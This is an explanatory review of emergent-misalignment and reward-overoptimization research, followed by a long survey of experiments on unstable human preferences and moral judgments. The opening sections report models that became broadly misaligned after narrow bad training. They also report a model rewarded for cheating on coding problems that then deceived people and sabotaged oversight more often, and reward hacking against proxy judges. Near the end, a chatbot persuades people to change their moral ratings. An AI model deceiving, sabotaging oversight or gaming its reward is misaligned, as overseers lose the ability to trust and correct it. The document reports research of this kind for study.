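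Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The model again became broadly misaligned. A reward is one number per answer, so it conveys very little information. From this they infer that general misbehaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

The researchers found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. One feature, called the "toxic persona", responds to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from human writing, including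 villains, and that training on bad code strengthens the villain, along with its other habits, because a villain is more likely to write such code.

Later work on other models fits this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) strengthened single features in four openly available models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Soligo (2025) compared models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The internal changes that made these models misaligned pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Removing one such direction improved the behaviour of models trained on other data.

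It is less clear how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both of their training runs. Seven runs showed the effect, and in five of them, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the model's skill at writing insecure code. Training on bad advice seems to cause broader misalignment than training on insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts from other fields. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

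### Whether good behaviour comes as a package

These results can be read hopefully, because if bad dispositions appear together, good ones may too, and developers could obtain many kinds of good behaviour by training on a few. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps, on fewer than 150 examples, the rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction, at least for the kinds of problems that chatbots are usually given.

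On the discouraging reading, the same connections let one narrow fault spoil unrelated behaviour. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice in the training data was wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at first deteriorated more, though they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Both readings are compatible with the data, but the evidence for easy repair is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o had been through extensive training in good behaviour before anyone damaged it, so the 150 examples may have restored a disposition they could not have created. The repair also did not fully carry over from health advice to code, since the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

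The experiments give clearer evidence that a model can represent values without acting on them. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of bad code is unlikely to have erased what it had learned about right and wrong. Some versions of o3-mini that were rewarded for bad answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which suggests they still represented the behaviour as bad. In a test closer to ordinary training, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real coding problems. It deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight, though it did not become broadly malicious.

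Yudkowsky and Soares call the original result good news of minor importance in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on their book's website. They doubt that the direction inside the model is goodness itself, since it might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They cite Llama 2, an older Meta model, as an example of poor judgment because it refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They also repeat their view that developers can't choose which goal a system ends up pursuing. The experiments support their view that a model may not reliably act on its idea of goodness, since a small amount of training changed its behaviour, but whether that idea is good enough to optimize is a separate question.

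### Optimizing against a learned judge

Barnett set the required standard at an ordinary person's judgment. He argued that Yudkowsky's own essay on wishes sets no higher standard, since it refers to the judgments the user would make. But a judge that is as accurate as a person on typical cases can still be unsafe to optimize against, because maximizing its score can lead to extreme cases where its judgments are wrong (extremal Goodhart).

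Developers already optimize against a learned judge whenever they use a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton designed the standard experiment for measuring how this goes wrong. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human raters. The researchers train a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's preference labels, then optimize a language model for the proxy's score. As the KL divergence between the language model and its original version grows, the gold score at first rises with the square root of that divergence, then declines. The curve resembles those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations of goals that leave something out.

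Researchers often describe the gain in gold score as d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at some value of d. If the formula continues to hold, the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that value, and further optimization makes the system worse than it was before training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a system on comparisons without a separate reward model, so these methods have the same problem.

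More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The largest achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

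The theory behind this result also indicates how hard developers can safely optimize. If they double the number of comparisons, they can roughly double the number of answers they use the proxy to choose from. Going further risks selecting for the proxy's mistakes. The theory assumes that an answer the data provide no information about has average value in expectation, so it gives no reason to expect disaster from such answers. If the fragility claim is right, this assumption would fail for a powerful system choosing among possible futures.

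Better reward models can postpone the decline. In *APLOT* (2025), several existing reward models stopped improving or got worse once the KL divergence exceeded 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of only about 19 answers. The paper's new method kept improving throughout the range tested. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models, each used to choose from up to 405 answers. The standard model gave its choices the highest scores, but the gold model rated those choices lowest, so a developer who saw only the proxy scores would have picked the worst of the three.

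These experiments support Grace about typical cases, since a learned judge improves the answers at first. They also show that the judge's errors matter more as selection becomes stronger. But they measure the quality of answers that a language model might write, so a falling score is not evidence that a slightly wrong goal would lose nearly everything. And because a model supplies the gold ratings, the experiments can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy, or faults in people's ratings.

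## What experiments show about unstable preferences

Since about 1970, psychologists and economists have looked for inconsistencies in people's ratings and choices. They ask for the same judgment in two ways that should get the same answer, then compare the responses. Most of the questions raise no moral issue, such as which bet to play or how much to pay for a bottle of wine.

An irrelevant detail may only shift a preference, as when someone offers a little more for the same chair. It may also reverse the preference, so that a person ranks A above B in one test and B above A in another. Sometimes the answers follow the irrelevant detail so closely that the person seems to have had no preference before being asked.

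### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

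Someone who prefers the safer of two bets should also put a higher price on it. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between safer and riskier imaginary bets, and picked the safer one about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they then put a higher price on the riskier bet. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time.

The students were not indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and when they chose the safer bet, the average rating was about 3.1 whether or not they later reversed. Carelessness does not explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it. The model's best fit required both kinds of reversal to be equally common, but 42.5% of all responses were reversals in the direction the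 researchers had predicted and 3.1% were in the other.

The effect was weaker when 66 students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for. They reversed their preference after about half of their choices of the safer bet and 27% of their choices of the riskier one. Sellers had asked an average of $3.56 more for the riskier bets than the bets' average payout, while buyers offered slightly less than the average payout.

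In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made every choice three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. When they chose the safer bet, they still priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time. The experimenter interviewed 11 of them afterwards and tried to persuade them to change their inconsistent answers, if necessary by describing a "money pump". Suppose a student prices the riskier bet at 800 points and the safer one at 400, but would rather play the safer one. The experimenter sells him the riskier bet for 800 points, swaps it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 400. The student now has no bet and 400 fewer points, and the experimenter can start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change anything,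 insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. The experiment with buying prices supports this, because the size of the possible loss affected only choices and the size of the possible win affected only prices. Later eye-tracking research also suggests that people pay more attention to the probabilities when choosing and to the amounts when pricing.

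The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods caused the reversals. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), describes experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted despite all their changes to the method (Collins and James, 2015). Grether and Plott found more reversals when they paid people according to their answers, though other economists have since questioned the measure used in that comparison. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

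Practice seems to reduce preference reversals more than money does. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of repetition, feedback and markets, and Collins and James credit all three with making reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about as common in one direction as in the other, as random error would produce. In another experiment, where people sold bets in repeated auctions, the dollar size of the reversals was significantly smaller by the last auctions.

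These are true reversals, since the same person ranks the same two bets in opposite orders. Some economists have suggested that preferences vary randomly from moment to moment, but the pattern of variation needed to explain the reversals is hard to justify. The effect is among the most reliable in the field, at least for people who are new to the task. Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict both the choices and the prices from the features of the bets, so the effect doesn't show that people's answers are arbitrary.

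### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known example of framing, in which a change of wording changes a choice, comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option.

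Each student saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't directly show anyone reversing a preference. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have taken the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. The other half may have preferred the same option in both.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra unit matters less than the one before. Suppose the strength of the feeling grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain then scores 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 scores only 8.2. In the other version, 400 certain deaths score −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths scores −16.3, so the gamble looks better. The wording matters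 because it moves the reference point from everyone dying to everyone living.

Wording also affects choices about real money. Tversky and Kahneman told another group that one participant in ten would play for cash. The game had a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Before it began, participants had to choose either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, which they would get only if they passed that first stage. In this group, 74% chose the sure $30. A separate group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, the same overall odds as in the two-stage game, and only 42% chose the $30. The two-stage description made a prize that was only 25% likely feel certain.

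Some of the effect in the disease problem may come from an incomplete description. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and a reader could reasonably take it to mean "at least 200". Someone who reads it that way can choose differently in the two versions without being inconsistent, because the versions then describe different programmes.

Replications confirm the effect but suggest that it is smaller than the first result. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem, with minor changes, in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants in total. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.60, meaning that the two groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for the original result. If answers centre on an even split, a d of 0.60 means that the share of people choosing the sure option differs by roughly 27 percentage points between the two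 versions, compared with 50 in the original. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers found an average d of about 0.3 across many kinds of framing, so the disease problem shows a stronger effect than most.

In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, which introduced prospect theory, to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original pattern appeared for 94% of the items, though often less strongly. This supports the theory's account of how people treat gains, losses and probabilities, but the study didn't retest the disease problem.

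Framing thus shifts people's attitude to risk, which reverses their choice if the options are close. In the disease problem the options are very close, since both programmes save 200 people on average. The result is not evidence that rewording would make people choose a programme that plainly saves fewer lives.

### Prices and arbitrary numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that an irrelevant number could greatly change how much people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that a random draw might make one of their answers binding.

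Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The correlation between the number and the offer ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, depending on the product. Psychologists call this anchoring, because the answer stays close to a number the person has just considered.

Because the students might not have known what a keyboard was worth, Ariely and colleagues ran further experiments with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which participants heard before they valued it. In one experiment, 132 people were divided into three groups. The first was asked whether they would listen to 30 seconds of the noise again for 10 cents, the second was asked the same about 50 cents, and the third was not asked. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for listening to noises of various lengths. The average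 was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. This gap did not narrow over nine rounds of listening and pricing.

When groups of six to eight people bid in a market for the chance to earn money by listening to noises, the bids within each group converged, but the level still depended on that group's anchor. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in the groups that had considered a dollar and 8 cents in those that had considered 10 cents.

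Within each experiment, people's answers were nevertheless orderly, and they always wanted more money for listening to a longer noise. Ariely and colleagues think that someone may start with only a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If an anchor leads her to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she must then be willing to pay at least $25 for the rare one. Her later choices will be consistent with one another, but only because she remembers the first. An observer who saw only those choices could wrongly conclude that she had a settled preference.

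This account predicts that the first anchor matters most, and another experiment with 44 people found that it did. They heard three different noises, each preceded by a question about 10, 50 or 90 cents. By the third noise, everyone had considered all three amounts. Those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45, even though the most recent amounts would have had the opposite effect.

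If these results held generally, they would suggest that people often have no definite price in mind before someone asks. But they have not replicated well. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a replication attempt by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

A larger experiment in Amsterdam found little or no anchoring. Each of 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce an anchor price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their lowest selling price. Each extra euro in the anchor raised the selling price by about 2 cents on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. Students with anchors in the top fifth asked for 7% more than those in the bottom fifth. In the 2003 experiment with social security numbers, the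 top fifth had offered two to three times as much as the bottom fifth.

The Amsterdam researchers suggest that anchoring may be weaker for familiar products and for obviously random numbers. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since the products in 2003 also included wine. The die may have mattered more, because people are unlikely to believe that a number they have just rolled contains a hint about a wine. In 2021, Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides combined 53 studies of anchored prices and found an average correlation of just under 0.3, below all six of the original correlations.

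An irrelevant number can shift the prices people give, but the size of the effect ranges from large to zero. The strongest conclusion, that people have no values underlying those prices, rests on the largest and least reproducible effects. Anchoring may still matter where it occurs, since another group of researchers found that an anchored price can persist long after the experiment, though the effect fades.

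### Choices people did not make

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues demonstrated it in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). A researcher showed the participant two photographs of young women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researcher then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On some trials the researcher used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

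The 120 participants each judged 15 pairs, with a swap in three of them. They noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, or about 26% if we include people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other cases, they accepted the wrong face and explained why they had chosen it, sometimes mentioning details, such as earrings, visible only in the photograph they had rejected. According to the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those for their real choices. Interviews afterwards indicated that people had missed the swaps rather than being too polite to mention them.

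Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* adds that an independent group had judged the paired women equally attractive. A participant who barely preferred one face had little reason to remember which it was, so failing to notice a switch doesn't show that they would also miss one between options they valued very differently.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a similar test with jam and tea, including some much less similar pairs. People tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled their supposed choice again. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the pair was cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or teas that smelled of mango and of the aniseed drink Pernod. Similarity therefore doesn't fully explain the missed swaps, but people may also miss a swap because they trust the experimenter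 or aren't paying attention.

A swap can also change what people like later. In a follow-up, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose between the same faces again and to rate them. Their choices and ratings shifted towards the face they wrongly believed they had chosen. This is better evidence of instability than the original result, which mainly concerns memory and self-knowledge. A person can have a real preference when choosing and forget it seconds later, but if being misled about that choice changes the next one, the preference was weak at best.

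Researchers have found the basic effect with faces, tastes and smells, and have since tried the method with moral opinions and with people comparing AI outputs. How often people miss a swap depends on the materials and on what counts as noticing.

### Paying to save birds

Economists use contingent valuation surveys to put a price on things that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline. They describe the good and ask people how much they would pay for it. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to shopping malls what they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

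This is called scope insensitivity, because people's answers hardly depend on how much of the good they are getting. A rational person need not pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds. If 2,000 birds are worth $80, that would mean paying $8,000, which many people cannot spare. Each extra bird may also be worth less as more are saved. But the decline would have to be extraordinarily steep to explain these answers. The first 2,000 birds are worth 4 cents each, while the other 198,000 add $8 in total, or about four thousandths of a cent each.

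Several explanations are plausible. People may picture a single oil-soaked bird and offer an amount that matches how they feel about it. Or they may give what they consider a fair contribution to a good cause, and would give about the same to any other. Either way, the answer reflects a real attitude, but it isn't a price for a particular number of birds.

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the economist Richard Carson accepts that surveys can produce answers that are insensitive to quantity, but argues that most formal tests find people willing to pay more for more. A particular weakness of the bird survey is that it described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, so a reader who focused more on the percentages than on the numbers would have seen little difference between the three versions.

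Carson also notes that Exxon sponsored much of the critical research and that several leading critics had testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies. These companies had a financial interest in the dispute because the surveys could determine how much they paid for an oil spill. That is a reason to give more weight to results from other researchers, though it does not show that the critics are wrong.

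The argument has since moved from whether offers rise with scope to whether they rise enough. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) respond to a 2012 paper on that question by Desvousges and two co-authors. The question is hard to settle because economic theory does not specify how much more 20,000 birds should be worth than 2,000. The OECD notes that contingent valuation remains controversial after thousands of studies, with one longstanding critic still calling it "hopeless".

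It is thus well established that scope insensitivity can occur, but there is no agreed figure for how common or how large it is. In the bird survey, it suggests that people had no definite price per bird until they were asked, and that the question did little to help them form one. It doesn't reverse a preference; nobody in the survey said that they would rather save fewer birds.

### What stays the same

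The bird survey gave each person only one number, which is hard to judge without another to compare it with. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. When each person rated only one candidate, the first got higher ratings. People who saw both preferred the second, because they could see how large the difference in jobs was. The comparison let them use information they cared about but had been unable to interpret, though comparing options side by side doesn't always reveal a truer preference.

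People also ranked things consistently when the prices they gave shifted. In the experiment with social security numbers, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lesser one, whatever their number was. In one of the noise experiments, 90 students set a price for listening to the noise after considering an amount taken from their social security number. Students with higher numbers asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for those with lower numbers. The students then ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and their numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. They seem to have had a fairly stable view of how unpleasant the noise was without having a consistent way to convert that into dollars.

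People agreed most clearly in preferring more money to less. Tversky and Kahneman asked 86 people to choose between two gambles. One had a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other had a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. All 86 chose the second gamble, which was $10 better whatever happened.

Even this preference depends on people seeing which option pays more. Another 150 people faced the same gambles split into two decisions. They first chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, then between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together make up the worse of the two gambles. Only 3% chose the combination that was $10 better. They are very unlikely to have wanted less money than the other 86 people did. They had made each decision separately,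 without adding up the outcomes.

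## How stable moral judgments and personal values are

Few of those experiments involved a moral question. Moral judgments might be steadier than preferences about bets or wine, because people expect them to be. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, note that nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. But someone who condemned capital punishment one day and accepted it the next, without learning anything new, would seem inconsistent.

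Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that moral judgments are any steadier than other preferences. They wrote in 2012 that these judgments change significantly when people are near freshly baked bread, when they are exposed to fart spray too faint to notice, and when they feel clean. They concluded that moral values are no easier to specify.

### Smells and cleanliness

The claim about the spray comes from a 2008 paper by psychologist Simone Schnall and colleagues, who reported that people judged misdeeds more harshly near a bad smell. The proposed explanation is that people mistake their disgust at the smell for a reaction to the misdeed. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind and found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations. The effect fell to −0.01 when they corrected for journals' tendency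 to publish positive results. They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had flaws that could have inflated it.

The effect was largest for disgusting tastes and smells, so those experiments seemed the most likely to replicate. In one 2011 experiment, 57 people drank something sweet, bitter or neutral, and the bitter drink led to harsher moral judgments. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported in 2020 that 11 laboratories had repeated the experiment with 1,137 people and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

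Disgust may still matter as a lasting trait. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people are disgusted and how strongly they condemn. This correlation compares different people, so it doesn't track changes within one person. Condemnation may also influence disgust, since Landy and Goodwin suggest that people who judge severely may notice more of the dirt that others leave behind.

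Studies conflict on how feeling clean affects moral judgment. Muehlhauser and Helm cited a 2010 paper in which it made people harsher, but a 2008 paper by Schnall and two co-authors found that it made them more lenient. In 2014, David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated both of the 2008 experiments. In one, participants solved word puzzles that included words about cleanliness. The effect size was 0.60 with 40 people in the original and 0.01 with 208 in the replication. In the other, participants washed their hands, and the effect size fell from 0.85 with 43 people to practically zero with 126. Schnall objected that too many ratings in the replications were at the top of the scale for a difference to show, but Johnson's team disputed this.

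For the bread example, Muehlhauser and Helm cited a 1994 paper on how pleasant fragrances affect task performance and willingness to help. Someone in a good mood may help a stranger more readily without changing their mind about what is right. So none of the three examples is good evidence that moral judgments shift with the surroundings.

### Wording, order and swapped answers

Question wording has a better-documented effect. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Kelsey McDonald and colleagues, covers 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 people. The experiments described the same outcomes either positively or negatively, as in the disease problem about lives saved and lives lost. When separate groups read the two versions, the average effect size was 0.50, or 0.22 after correction for publication bias. The corrected figure corresponds to a difference of roughly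 10 percentage points at most, compared with about 27 in the large replication of the disease problem.

The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that differences like this leave most judgments unchanged. If 55% of one group approve of an act and 45% of the other group do, the wording may have changed as few as one answer in ten. She concluded that framing undermines the reliability of moral intuitions much less than critics had claimed. But one in ten is a minimum, because the wording may push some people towards approval and others away from it, and these changes cancel out in the totals.

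The order of questions can also affect moral judgments, even those of experts. In one well-known case, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by turning it onto a track where it will kill one person. In a related case, the bystander can save the five by pushing a man into the trolley's path. Most people accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man, but people who consider the push first are more likely to judge the two acts alike. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people. It also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles, such as that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects were no smaller among participants who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

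In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg adapted their experiment with swapped photographs to moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate on a paper questionnaire how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. The researchers then used a trick with the paper to replace two of the statements with their opposites, leaving the ratings in place. A person who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

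Because a reversal changed only a few words, some people may have misread the new statement and gone on defending their real opinion. Others argued so clearly for the reversed statement that they can't have misread it. But someone can defend a position for a minute, believing it is their own, and return to their old view by the next day.

### Asking again a week later

Interpreting any of these results requires knowing how often people change their answers to the same question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), then rated it again about a week later with only the characters' names changed.

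About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, which reversed the person's verdict. The share that reversed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and 54% of participants reversed at least one verdict. The reversals averaged 3.6 points out of a possible 6, so they were not mostly small movements around the middle of the scale.

Philosophers would not object to these changes if people had thought of better reasons, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same questions a third time and analysed the answers of 241 people. A change of mind based on reasons should usually last, but a verdict that had reversed between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again before the third. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and they accounted for less than a fifth of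 the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking did not change their ratings more often.

Most of the changes therefore seem to have had no reason behind them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that they could still be partly measurement error, because people may take less care over an online survey than over a real life-or-death decision. But researchers who use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarians would classify about one in seven differently the following week.

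### Choosing who gets a kidney

Hospitals often have too few kidneys for the patients who need them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies described each patient by the years of life the transplant would add, the number of elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, weight, and the hours the patient could work afterwards. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged so that people would be less likely to recognize the repeats.

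The 52 people in the analysis gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time, on average, for three pairs chosen to be easy, and 86% to 88% of the time for three hard pairs. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years, had waited longer and had a dependant. The second would gain 20 years and could work more, but was obese. People split almost evenly between the two. In the smaller study, 19 people gave their usual answer 90% to 95% of the time, on average, for the pairs intended to be hard. The paper's abstract says people changed 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial pairs, but its tables show lower rates.

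These percentages depend on how stability is measured. A person who chooses the same patient in 17 of 20 presentations is 85% stable by this measure, yet two of their answers picked at random would disagree 27% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would score about 59% on average, because whichever side came up more often would count as their usual answer. So people were much more consistent than chance on the hard pairs, but far from fully consistent.

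People seem to have departed from their usual answers because the choice was close, rather than because they were careless. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature, then calculated a score for each patient. On the hard pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were closer together gave less stable answers, and the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43. People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, which suggests that they were not being careless.

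The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. Even for an imaginary participant who applied fixed rules perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement within a person could come from fitting a model to just 60 choices. The models used to compare different people were also more precise, because each used all of a person's sessions.

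### Telling a change of mind from noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports on 404 people who completed at least three sessions of a larger version of the study. Each patient now had eight features, including past crimes and the chance that their body would reject the kidney. On the six repeated pairs, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

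The models of a person's choices also matched slightly less closely when more time passed between sessions. The correlation was only −0.12, but it suggests that some people's priorities changed, because random error would make sessions differ by about the same amount regardless of the time between them.

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as a view that develops with experience, from arbitrary ones due to tiredness or inattention. They split participants at the median on two measures: how steadily they answered the repeated pairs, and how closely their models agreed from one session to the next. The 147 people steadier on both measures tended to rely on fewer features as the study went on. The 153 less steady on both kept using many features and often changed the weight they gave them. Because the groups were split at the median, their sizes don't show what proportion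 of people have unstable morals in absolute terms.

People might have come to rely on fewer features because they had worked out what they care about, which would make their later answers the better guide. Or they might have grown tired and looked only at the most important line on the screen, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, even choices repeated over many days, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

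A persuasive conversation can change people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as promoting an underperforming relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to argue for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts the chatbot had urged them to judge more leniently had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. Among the 26 people it had urged to be stricter about some act, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.7. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations hardly changed on average.

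The averages moved towards the middle of the scale but did not cross it. Some of this movement would happen without any persuasion, because unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by less extreme ones. The neutral condition mixed high and low ratings, so these movements would largely cancel out, and its steady average is weaker evidence against this explanation than it looks. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled the explanation out. If so, the experiment shows that a short conversation can immediately shift a moral judgment and that the shift can last at least two weeks. Such a change is not necessarily a fault, since a person who found the chatbot's argument good had a reason to change their judgment.

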